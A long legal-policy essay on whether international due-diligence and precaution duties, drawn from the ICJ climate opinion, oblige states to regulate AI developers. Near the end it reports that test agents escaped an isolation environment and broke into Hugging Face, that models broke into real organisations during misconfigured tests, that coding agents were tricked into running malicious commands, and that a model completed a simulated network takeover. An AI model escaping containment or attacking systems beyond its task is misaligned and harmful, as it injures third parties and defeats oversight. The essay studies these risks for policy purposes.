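Kratsios (2026) stated the American position in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the US delegation in New Delhi. In the same month, February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote in the UN General Assembly on appointing 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The panel's job is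 to assess existing research in an annual report, not to regulate AI, but the American delegate called it and a related UN dialogue a "significant overreach".

President Trump has since made the same point. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also spoke of "bad elements" that needed careful management (Hindustan Times, *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, objecting that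 it could lead towards global governance.

China fits the objection less well. At the February vote, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, recalled the bloc's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI governance. China's own delegate asked the new panel to concentrate on building capacity in poorer countries. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI should benefit all humanity and objected to closed groupings of states, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) (SI, for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI). None of these statements rejects binding rules, but they don't commit China to limits on its developers either, because a government can favour an international framework in general and still reject any text that is proposed.

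Declining to sign a treaty does not remove a customary duty. The ICJ held that treaty and custom exist separately even where their content overlaps (para. 310 of the United Nations text), and that customary obligations are the same for every state, whatever treaties it has joined (para. 315). States are free not to conclude treaties, although on climate they must try in good faith to reach some form of collective action (para. 304).

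The American statements are also compatible with a duty on states to stop companies on their territory from seriously harming another country. Kratsios objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control" and said that AI governance must be local, and the delegate in New York complained about the UN's mandate. The United States argued for a duty of that kind when it brought the Trail Smelter claim as the injured party.

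International lawyers recognise an exception for a persistent objector, a state that openly opposed a customary rule while it was forming and has opposed it ever since. The ICJ declared in 1996 that the duty to prevent environmental harm was part of international law, so a state cannot escape that duty by starting to object thirty years later.

The consent objection is much stronger if the existing duty does not cover the harms AI might cause. States would then have to create a new rule, or widen the old one, through their practice. The ICJ said in the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases that such practice should be extensive and virtually uniform, and include that of the states whose interests are specially affected. A customary rule about AI developers could hardly form if the country that hosts so many of them opposed it.

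The joint steps taken by the United States and China are harder to classify. Both endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the February summit, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, although the United States had not joined the previous year's statement in Paris. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that in September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which both governments describe in nearly the same words in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By mid-November the channel was not yet working, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems, as VOA reported.

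Warning another country about a dangerous incident resembles the duty to notify and consult that the ICJ described for environmental risks (para. 299), so a lawyer might cite the channel as early state practice. But practice counts towards custom only if states act out of a sense of legal obligation, and these two governments seem to be acting out of prudence. Their presidents agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but they left the agreement out of every written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

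### The dangers of holding back

Cass Sunstein's objection to precaution as a general rule, that acting and not acting both carry risks, applies to AI. A model that can help design a pathogen may also help design the vaccine. If a government bars public access to a system that finds software flaws, hospital administrators may be unable to use it to repair their networks before an attack. A lawyer who invokes precaution against releasing such a system has to explain why the same principle does not count against withholding it.

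Kratsios made the political version of this argument in New Delhi. He compared AI with nuclear power, which in his view governments abandoned for decades out of fear. He said that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" weakens competition, protects established companies, and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. The point about established companies is the most concrete, because a large company can spread the expense of a safety test over far more customers than a new one can.

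The ICJ said states should share technical knowledge partly to reduce the chance that a measure against climate change itself causes significant cross-border harm (para. 285 of the United Nations text). An AI company could similarly ask whether the government has assessed the risks of its own restrictions.

The usual answer is that Principle 15 treats the two sides differently. It applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage", and restraint mostly causes delay. A drug that arrives in 2031 instead of 2029 still reaches patients eventually, but no government can undo the escape of an engineered epidemic. On this view, a state that is unsure about both dangers should guard first against the irreversible one.

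The answer is good but incomplete. A patient who dies in 2030 has suffered an irreversible loss, and if enough patients die, the loss is serious. Anyone who wants to apply Principle 15 to AI will find it hard to set these deaths aside by replying that the principle concerns damage to the environment, and that a medicine nobody has invented yet is a forgone benefit, not damage. She must first extend the principle from the environment to human life, and she cannot then easily refuse to count the lives that the technology would have saved.

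Where restraint creates a threat of irreversible damage, Principle 15 supports both sides and can't settle the question. A government would have to compare the two threats, and the opinions give no method for doing so. This is a serious difficulty for a general ban, which gives up the benefits along with the dangers, but a minor one for a rule that a company must test its most capable models and show the results to a regulator. A few weeks of testing delays a vaccine very little and may reveal whether the pathogen problem is real.

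### A standard too vague to apply

Even lawyers who welcome the climate opinions have complained that the opinions leave due diligence too vague to apply. Mayer, a climate lawyer at the University of Reading, notes that the ICJ calls the standard stringent and wants courts to apply it objectively, but gives no concrete method for deciding whether a state has complied. He adds that such general statements may support opposing political arguments and hinder negotiations. For example, a government that has done very little can claim that it did its best in its circumstances, while its critics dispute this.

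The ITLOS opinion has the same weakness. The tribunal said a diligent state must have legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, but did not explain what happens if one is missing. On a strict reading, a government that controlled a hazard well through executive orders would be in breach because it had no statute. If having some of the items is enough, nearly every state already complies.

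Mayer thinks the ICJ hinted at a solution. A court could look for signs, or indicia, that a state is making a proper effort overall. It would ask whether the government has a long-term strategy and medium-term targets, whether its policies match them, and whether it has taken the procedural steps the law requires. One gap would prove little, but repeated failures would create a presumption of breach, which the state could rebut. The European Court of Human Rights took roughly this approach in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), where it relied on several "critical lacunae" in Swiss climate policy to find that Switzerland had not met its obligations.

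This is a sensible method, and judges are used to open standards. Domestic courts have applied "reasonable care" to drivers and surgeons for generations. But they have done so over thousands of cases, and the ICJ decides only a few a year. Mayer leaves open which signs a court should use and how much weight to give each.

The method is also harder to apply to AI because many of the signs he lists, such as national plans and emissions inventories, come from the climate treaties. Without those treaties, a court would have fewer signs to use. It could still compare a government's conduct with its statements. If ministers have warned that AI might kill large numbers of people, but no official has the power to inspect the companies they were talking about, a judge would have some evidence to consider. But under this test a government would do better by never mentioning the danger, unless the state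 also had a duty to find out about it.

### A duty to investigate but not to prohibit

A more modest, middle reading survives most of these objections. On this reading, the opinions support duties to investigate, assess and supervise the risks of AI development, but no duty to prohibit it. The reading is reconstructed from the ICJ's text and extended by analogy to AI, which the judges did not consider.

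The duty to investigate comes from the Court's statement that states must actively pursue the science they need to judge a risk. The duty to assess comes from its description of environmental impact assessment as an expression of "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment" (para. 297 of the United Nations text). Customary law does not specify what an assessment must contain, and each state may decide that in its legislation or when it authorises a project (para. 298). The duty to supervise comes from the requirement that states regulate private operators and monitor and enforce the rules. Where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm, a state may also have to notify and consult other states (para. 299).

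These duties can apply without a ban because the Court distinguishes procedural steps from substantive measures against a risk (para. 295), and a state can be responsible for breaching either one separately (para. 289). In Pulp Mills, Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but not its substantive ones, so the Orion mill stayed open. A government could similarly be in breach for never examining an AI system that it would have been entitled to allow.

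The best argument against a duty to prohibit comes from what the two courts said about fossil fuels. ITLOS held that the law of the sea convention does not require states to stop emitting at once (para. 199 of its opinion). Mayer stresses that the ICJ did not find fossil fuel production, licences or subsidies unlawful in themselves. No treaty prohibits them, and states generally do not treat oil production as illegal. He reads the licences as one element in an overall judgment of the state's effort. If an activity whose dangers the Court considered indisputable is not unlawful in itself, it is hard to argue that AI development is unlawful on weaker evidence of danger.

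Two differences between fossil fuels and AI make it easier to justify stopping a particular AI system than closing a particular oil field. Every economy still runs partly on fossil fuels, so an immediate halt to their use would cause great hardship, while a country can do without a model that nobody has released. A single AI system might also cause a disaster by itself, whereas one oil field adds very little to global warming.

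For that reason, a state may sometimes have to stop a company even under the middle reading. If an assessment produced reliable evidence that a model would give real help to people planning mass killings abroad, the state would have to take appropriate measures (para. 293), and blocking the release might be the only one that worked. Supervision would be close to useless if the regulator could never refuse anything. The middle reading rejects a general duty to prohibit AI development before anyone has such evidence about a particular system.

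This would satisfy neither side. Druzin and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, and they could object that a company may finish building a dangerous system while officials are still studying it. That is a real drawback, especially if the danger appears suddenly, without earlier, smaller accidents. The US government might object less to the duty's content than to its basis in international law. Kratsios called frameworks that safeguard the public interest "necessary" to earn the public's trust, but he wanted national legislators to write them, with no international obligation behind them. A customary duty that leaves the content of the assessment to national law comes fairly close to what he asked for.

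The middle reading still works only if the first objection fails. The ICJ described the duties to assess, supervise and pursue the science as parts of a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. If that duty covers only environmental harm, a state that never examines its AI companies breaks no customary rule about prevention, even a modest one.

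## Whether the duty to prevent harm covers more than the environment

The ICJ had no reason to ask whether the duty to prevent harm reaches beyond the environment, because its case was about emissions. A lawyer who wants to apply the duty to AI can argue that the environmental duty is one branch of the wider no-harm rule, under which a state may not let anyone use its territory to harm other states. Or she can accept that the duty covers only the environment and argue that the AI disaster she fears would damage the environment too.

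### The wider rule

The view that the duty covers more than the environment starts from Corfu Channel, the 1949 judgment about naval mines, which refers to "acts contrary to the rights of other States" and does not mention the environment. In paragraph 272 of the United Nations text of its 2025 climate opinion, the Court listed that passage among the authorities for the environmental duty, alongside the Trail Smelter award and its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

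Paragraph 133 gives the broad view more support. There the Court referred to "the general nature of the no harm principle from which the Court derived" the environmental duty. The phrase appears in a summary of what most participants had argued, so it is not quite a holding. But the Court accepted those participants' conclusion and gave no other origin for the duty. Mayer also says the Court deduced the climate duty from more general obligations, including the one in Corfu Channel. If that is right, the general obligation still exists alongside the environmental rule that judges drew from it.

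The wider rule is also older than environmental law. In 2025, the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN expert body that codifies international law, appointed Penelope Ridings to study due diligence. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025), a talk to European government lawyers, traced the concept through cases on neutrality, the treatment of foreigners and the protection of diplomats. One early example is the Alabama Claims arbitration of 1872. Private British shipyards had built warships for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, and the United States blamed Britain for letting them sail. The arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold.

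That dispute is closer to the AI question than the smelter case is, in that a private firm built something dangerous and somebody else used it against another country. But the two governments had agreed on the standard of due diligence in an 1871 treaty, and Britain did not accept that the treaty's rules had been law when the ships left port. The award is good evidence that states can owe such a duty outside environmental matters, but weaker evidence that they owe it without agreeing to it.

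### Reasons to keep the duty environmental

The ICJ rejected the argument that prevention covers only direct cross-border harm and held that the duty extends to "global environmental concerns" (para. 134). Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at the University of Toronto, notes in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that all the Court's earlier judgments on the rule came from disputes about environmental effects across a border. The Court therefore extended the duty to the global climate system, but the duty still concerned environmental harm. The Institute of International Law (2025), a private association of scholars and judges, likewise adopted a resolution on preventing environmental harm in areas that no state controls.

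The Court's 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide also poses a difficulty for the broad view. The Court held that Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the killings at Srebrenica. But it added in paragraph 429 that it was not laying down general law for all obligations of prevention, and that it was not deciding whether states have a general duty, outside the texts on specific fields, to stop others from violating international norms.

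The Court declined to decide in this passage whether a general duty exists, though opponents sometimes read it as denying one. The Court also took part of its climate standard of due diligence from the same judgment, so it is willing to apply a standard of care from one field in another, but that does not help much if there is no duty for the standard to apply to.

The most detailed text on prevention is the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of articles on how states should authorise and regulate dangerous activities. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only "took note" of them, according to a United Nations introduction to the subject. Both sides can cite them, because article 2 defines harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, which is wider than the ICJ's wording, but article 1 covers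 only activities that risk significant harm "through their physical consequences". An earlier Commission draft contained the same limit.

According to the commentary to the articles, the Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary and socio-economic policies to keep the subject manageable. That reason concerns the scope of a drafting project and does not imply that states have no duties regarding other kinds of harm.

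The commentary also requires the harm to follow from the physical nature of the activity itself, which is a bigger obstacle to applying the articles to AI. In the Commission's example of a stockpile of weapons, the articles cover the risk that the stockpile explodes by accident, but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons to start a war. A developer could argue that criminal misuse of its model is like that use of the weapons and so falls outside the articles. The argument is weaker if the system acts without anyone directing it, because then no other person's decision comes between the activity and the harm. Even then, a government could say that software has no physical quality of the kind the Commission meant.

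### Cyber operations as a test

Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether the Corfu Channel rule applies to harm done through computers. Private hackers cause much of this harm, so the dispute is the closest available evidence of how states would treat AI.

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a norm, which is voluntary, that a state should not knowingly let anyone on its territory use information technology to commit internationally wrongful acts. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR), recounts how a second group added detail in 2021. According to that group, a state knows of the misuse if it is aware of it or if someone has notified it in good faith. It should then take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop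 the activity, but need not monitor everything that happens on its networks.

Many governments say that the norm also reflects a binding rule:

- **Binding law.** France, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and Costa Rica have each taken this position in national statements. The African Union did so in a common position of January 2024 and the European Union in a declaration of November 2024.
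- **No established rule.** The United Kingdom and New Zealand have said that they do not see enough support for a customary rule specific to cyberspace. Israel has stressed that states chose to make the norm voluntary. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the practice, or the belief in a legal obligation, that would make due diligence a general duty at all.

The two regional organisations represent about eighty countries, though many of their members have never published a position of their own. More states support the broad view than oppose it, but under the North Sea Continental Shelf test, the positions of the states that a rule would affect most also matter. The United States has rejected more than the others, because its statement would exclude both a cyber rule and an AI rule. A government that doubts only a cyber rule could still accept one for AI.

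Newer texts have not settled whether the duty extends beyond the environment. A UN working group on cybersecurity finished five years of talks in July 2025. Its mandate, quoted in the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report*, required adoption by consensus, so a few governments could keep disputed language out. Digital Watch reported that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed by how little the draft reflected their discussions of due diligence. In June 2026 UNIDIR still listed as unresolved the duty's legal status, the conduct it requires, the level of knowledge needed and the threshold of harm.

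A weakness of the British and New Zealand position, however, is that it assumes a general rule needs fresh practice for each new technology. On climate change, the ICJ applied the existing duty without first looking for a separate custom about greenhouse gases. If judges treated the no-harm rule the same way, they would ask whether its terms cover harm from computers, and the lack of agreement on a special cyber rule would matter less.

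### A wider duty may also be a weaker one

Even if the duty to prevent harm extends beyond the environment, not everything in the climate opinion would apply to other kinds of harm. Corfu Channel covers what a state "knowingly" allows. UNIDIR reads the judgment as requiring that the state know of a potential harm to another state's rights, and that reasonable action have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The presence of the source of harm on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew. The environmental duty applies earlier, once there is a risk of significant harm.

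If a ministry learns that criminals are using an AI system on servers in its country to attack hospitals abroad, it has to act under the version of the duty that France or Germany accepts for cyberspace. If no attack has happened but outside researchers suspect the system could help with one, the Corfu Channel rule does not clearly cover the case. The climate opinion's low threshold of plausible indications might cover it if the harm were environmental.

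When the ILC discussed Ridings's first report in July 2026, Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, proposed treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation. The prevention principle would develop that rule for the environment, with its own threshold of significant harm and its requirement of impact assessments. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state has complied. He warned his colleagues that if they treated environmental law as a template for everything, they might carry its rules into other fields "only through distortion".

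This arrangement fits the cases better than either side's position. It explains why the ICJ could cite a judgment about naval mines in an opinion about the climate, and why it tied precaution to the environmental duty. But it weakens the middle reading, on which states must investigate AI development but need not prohibit it. The duty to assess belongs to the environmental branch, and as far as the ICJ has said, the duty to pursue the science does too. A state that never examined its AI developers might therefore comply with the no-harm rule as long as it knew of no actual threat.

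A supporter of the middle reading can answer that with Oyarzábal's point that due diligence has long covered what a state ought to have known, judged by the vigilance expected of a good government, and that better technology raises this standard. In Corfu Channel, the Court had no direct proof that Albania knew about the mines. It inferred knowledge because Albania watched the strait so closely that nobody could have laid them unnoticed. A government with a well-staffed AI institute and regular access to developers' test results would find it hard to claim ignorance. A government with neither could do so more easily, which gives governments a reason not to look for risks unless the law also obliges them to.

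According to Oyarzábal, several governments argued in the ICJ climate case that due diligence extends beyond purely environmental harm and does not depend on the harm being significant. The Court did not adopt that view, but the pleadings count as statements by states about the law, and a later court could rely on them.

### How well different AI harms fit

The answer depends a good deal on the type of harm. The table compares five possible harms under the environmental duty, the 2001 articles and the Corfu Channel rule.

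| Harm | Environmental duty | 2001 articles | Corfu Channel rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen spreads abroad | Arguable; clear if it kills wildlife | Physical harm, but doubtful where a criminal misuses the system | Probably, if the state knew |
| An attack damages a foreign power grid | Only if it also causes pollution or similar damage | Physical harm, with the same doubt about misuse | Probably, if the state knew |
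| An intruder copies files from a foreign government | No | No physical harm | Disputed |
| Fraud or manipulation harms people abroad | No | No physical harm | Only in unusual cases |
| Humanity becomes extinct | Very probably | Physical harm, but the cause matters | Yes, if the state knew |

The pathogen could fall within the environmental duty even if it infected only people. The ICJ said in 1996, and recalled in 2025 (para. 155), that the environment represents "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings". A court could decide that a lethal organism spreading through the air and water damages the environment in that sense. A power cut would be harder to treat as environmental damage, however many patients died, because it would leave the environment largely unchanged.

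An intrusion into a foreign ministry's computers causes no physical damage, so the argument has to rest on the ministry's rights. Many governments think that such an intrusion can violate sovereignty. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule of this kind for cyber operations, and international law does not generally prohibit spying. The argument is harder to make if the intruder is a private company's AI system. The UN norm concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which a company does not ordinarily commit because most international law does not bind it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations, addresses this by asking whether the act would have been unlawful if the state had done it. That solution is sensible, but not all states have adopted it.

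Fraud fits the duty least well. A pensioner in Portugal who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice has been seriously harmed, but it is hard to name a right of Portugal that the scammer infringed. Manipulation fits better when it targets an election, because states have a right to choose their governments without coercive interference, but most persuasion is not coercive.

Ridings thinks the main open question about a general duty is which rights would trigger it. *La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024), the outline that led to the ILC project, used a wider phrase, "rights and interests". Nearly any serious harm affects some interest of a state, so including "interests" could extend the duty to fraud, export bans or changes in interest rates, which is presumably why many governments would resist the wider phrase.

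The dispute about scope hardly matters for extinction. Most of the ways an AI system might kill everyone, such as an engineered epidemic or a nuclear war, would also do great damage to the living world, and the ICJ's description of the environment includes human health. Someone concerned mainly with extinction can therefore rely on the environmental duty, including precaution, without proving that a wider rule exists. They would still have difficulty proving the danger. The danger of a cyberattack on a hospital is much easier to prove, but the environmental duty is much harder to apply to it.

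The duty already applies to AI companies through their data centres, which use large amounts of electricity. Where that power comes from gas or coal, states must regulate the emissions as they would any others. But a duty to limit emissions does not require states to regulate what the models can do, and a state could meet it while allowing a dangerous system that ran entirely on solar power.

### What would settle the point

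Consistent statements by governments would do most to settle the matter. According to *International Law Commission*, Ridings's page about her work there, the General Assembly's legal committee was due to begin discussing her first report on 26 October 2026, and the Commission has asked states for examples of their practice for her second. Governments could use their replies to say whether they want the no-harm rule to cover AI. Having an objection on record would help a government if such a rule formed later.

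The International Law Commission's own project will take longer. The Commission put due diligence on its long-term list in 2024 and began work in 2025, according to its *Due diligence in international law* (2025). Ridings addressed the central question in a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, asking whether the ICJ had "opened the door" to a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had confined due diligence to a standard attached to other duties. Her answer will not bind anyone, but courts often cite the Commission's work. The project may produce no clear answer. Oyarzábal recalls that a study group of the International Law Association, a private body, gave up on the same subject because it could not find a workable method for comparing different fields.

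In July 2026 the International Law Commission also took up the identification and legal consequences of obligations owed to the international community as a whole (*Recent Developments*, 2026). Whether a duty belongs to this class affects who may complain of a breach. The ICJ included the environmental duty. If a wider no-harm duty fell outside the class, only an injured state could object to another country's failure to restrain its AI developers, and perhaps only after the injury had occurred.

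The quickest authoritative answer would come from the ICJ. No government seems to have publicly proposed asking the Court about AI, though a minor academic proposal could easily have gone unnoticed. International lawyers have mostly focused on autonomous weapons and the use of AI to choose military targets, according to Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025). That article considers extinction risk but draws its lessons on enforcement from the International Criminal Court. The United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024) describes the climate request as an effort to address a "systemic global challenge", and supporters of an AI request could easily describe theirs the same way.

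No state has a veto in the General Assembly. In 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the ICJ about nuclear weapons, despite opposition from the United States, the United Kingdom and France. A request about AI could also pass over American opposition. The question would need careful wording. If the Assembly asked only about environmental damage, it would learn little about cyberattacks, and if it asked about every harm from AI, the judges might answer too generally to be useful.

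The nuclear case also shows that a request for an advisory opinion can leave the most important question unanswered. The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, the situation that mattered most to nuclear-armed governments. On AI, the judges could similarly confirm that a state must stop attacks it knows about, but leave open whether it must look for dangers it doesn't know about.

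## Whether the evidence of AI risk is strong enough

If a court held that the duty to prevent harm covers AI, it would then have to decide what the evidence shows. On the ICJ's scale, a state may not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". It must take appropriate measures once there is reliable evidence of a risk, and it owes a more demanding standard of care once there is generally recognised scientific evidence that significant harm is highly probable.

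AI's dangers differ too much for AI as a whole to have one place on that scale. Researchers have watched AI systems break into computer networks. A randomised trial tested whether AI helps novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus, but it settled little. Researchers disagree about the basic theory of whether people could permanently lose control of an AI system.

### Two scientific panels and no IPCC

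Governments could hardly dispute the IPCC's findings in the climate proceedings, because their own delegates had reviewed the wording. Two bodies now review AI research to inform governments, but neither asks governments to approve its text.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition appeared in January 2025, followed by an interim update that October. By then, its authors thought the field was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026.

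The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN panel whose appointment the United States opposed in February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour. The 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants. At most two come from any country, and two are American and two are Chinese. They serve in a personal capacity, and the United Nations does not review or approve their findings.

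The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reviews existing research on subjects from crop forecasts to deepfakes. The panel first met on 3 March and had published the report by July. It found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will follow instructions. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. This is very nearly the argument for precaution, although the panel has no mandate to recommend policy.

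| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 1990 | January 2025 | July 2026 (preliminary) |
| Authors | Experts who review thousands of papers | More than 100 experts under one chair | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
| Governments' part in the wording | They review drafts and go through each summary line by line | Advisers they nominate comment on drafts | None |
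| Frequency | Every five to seven years | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs on single topics |
| Treatment of doubt | Graded levels of confidence | Prose on the evidence and disagreements | A list of questions the panel cannot yet answer |

A court should be careful about counting the two AI reports as separate confirmations. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several central points, including the evidence dilemma. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in a United Nations press release that the panel's findings on inequality were "independently verified". In its disclaimer, however, the panel claims only "a broad consensus" among its members and does not expect any of them to endorse every point.

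A judge could still rely on either report as expert evidence. But a government could dispute a finding without contradicting its own delegates, and the United States could add that it voted against the UN panel's appointments. This matters most at the top of the ICJ's scale, because evidence is hard to describe as "generally recognised" if no body exists through which states recognise it. It matters very little at the bottom, where a single good laboratory could supply a plausible indication today. The scientists who met in 1979 did not need governments' approval to find carbon dioxide's effect on the climate plausible.

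UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew a stronger conclusion when the panel's report came out: "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). He is right about the general danger, since every government can read the report. But under the Corfu Channel rule, a claimant would have to show that a state knew of a particular threat on its territory, and a global survey of the research does not prove that.

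### How the harm would happen and how likely it is

Scientists may understand how a harm would come about without knowing how probable it is, or they may disagree about whether it could come about at all. Druzin and colleagues think precaution is meant for both cases, but the courts have mostly dealt with doubts about probability. In the 1999 bluefin tuna dispute, the parties disagreed about whether the stock was recovering, but nobody doubted that heavy fishing can deplete a stock. Similarly, physicists knew that carbon dioxide traps heat long before anyone could say how much warming to expect.

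The climate opinions fit that history, since both courts wrote about uncertainty over how likely and how serious the harm is (ITLOS opinion, para. 242; ICJ opinion, para. 283). Neither court had to consider what a state must do when respected experts think the feared chain of events cannot happen.

A government with AI developers would be reading precaution too narrowly if it therefore argued that precaution applies only after scientists accept the mechanism. Anyone who doubts that a mechanism works also thinks the probability of harm may be zero, so the doubt is about probability too. The seabed chamber's 2011 wording was also broad enough to cover this doubt, since the chamber did not distinguish between reasons why the evidence might be insufficient.

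The broader reading needs some limit, or every state would have to act on any frightening story. The words "plausible indications" suggest one, although neither court defined them. For a risk to be plausible, competent researchers should be able to explain how the harm could occur and defend the explanation against criticism. An indication is something observed, so a thought experiment would not be enough. On this reading, experts' worry alone would not meet the threshold, though most experts would not have to agree.

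### Attacks on computer networks

The best public tests of AI-assisted hacking come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that has tested more than 30 advanced systems since 2023. Its engineers built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. They estimate the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second simulation, of an attack on industrial control systems. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a later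 version took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the industrial attack.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones, because nobody was defending them and setting off an alarm had no penalty. The institute had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that the model could take over small, weakly defended systems once somebody had let it in, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. That uncertainty gives only limited help to a government reluctant to act, because the duty concerns significant harm, and a clinic or a water company with an old, poorly maintained network can suffer significant harm from an attack.

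Test results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. The institute does not yet know whether this is a new, faster trend.

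Results also depend on how much computing power the attacker can use. Folkerts, Payne, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time they multiplied the computing power available to a model, it got further into the attack, and they found no point at which the gains stopped. A test with a fixed amount of computing power therefore shows the least that a model can do.

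The same AI skills help defenders. The UN panel reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. But the panel also found documented cases of criminals using AI in cyberattacks, and tests in which attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. Nobody has convincingly shown whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

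By the summer of 2026 the evidence included real attacks as well as simulations. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI and METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published separate reports in August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April that it had misconfigured.

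Companies have an obvious interest in keeping such failures quiet, so their admissions deserve some weight. The suspicion that frightening claims are advertising is fair when an AI company boasts about what a new model can do, but it is much less convincing when a company tells its customers that it broke into somebody else's computers.

The evidence of cyber harm is well above "plausible indications". The mechanism is undisputed, a government body has measured it under controlled conditions, and intrusions have happened. This is probably reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm, at least to weakly defended systems. It falls short of the highest threshold because an intrusion does not necessarily cause significant harm, and because criminals were attacking hospitals before they had AI, so a court would want to know how much damage AI adds.

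Tests against networks with active defenders would help answer that, and the institute plans to run some. If models also succeeded in those tests, or if investigators traced a major failure of hospitals or power supplies to an AI system, the case for the highest threshold would become strong. The case would weaken if, for several years, defenders used AI to find flaws faster than attackers could exploit them and losses fell.

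### Biological weapons

Few people dispute that an engineered pathogen could kill a great many people, but researchers do not know how much AI helps someone trying to make one. That person can get instructions from an AI model but still has to carry them out, and laboratory work depends a good deal on practice.

Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. Half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

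The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, because those percentages represent only four successful people in one group and five in the other. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

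The trial also provides little evidence about newer models or more capable users. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model, with its safeguards removed, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it can give them help beyond what they could find elsewhere. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Its report is consistent with the trial, because a group with trained staff and a working laboratory may gain from advice that a beginner cannot use.

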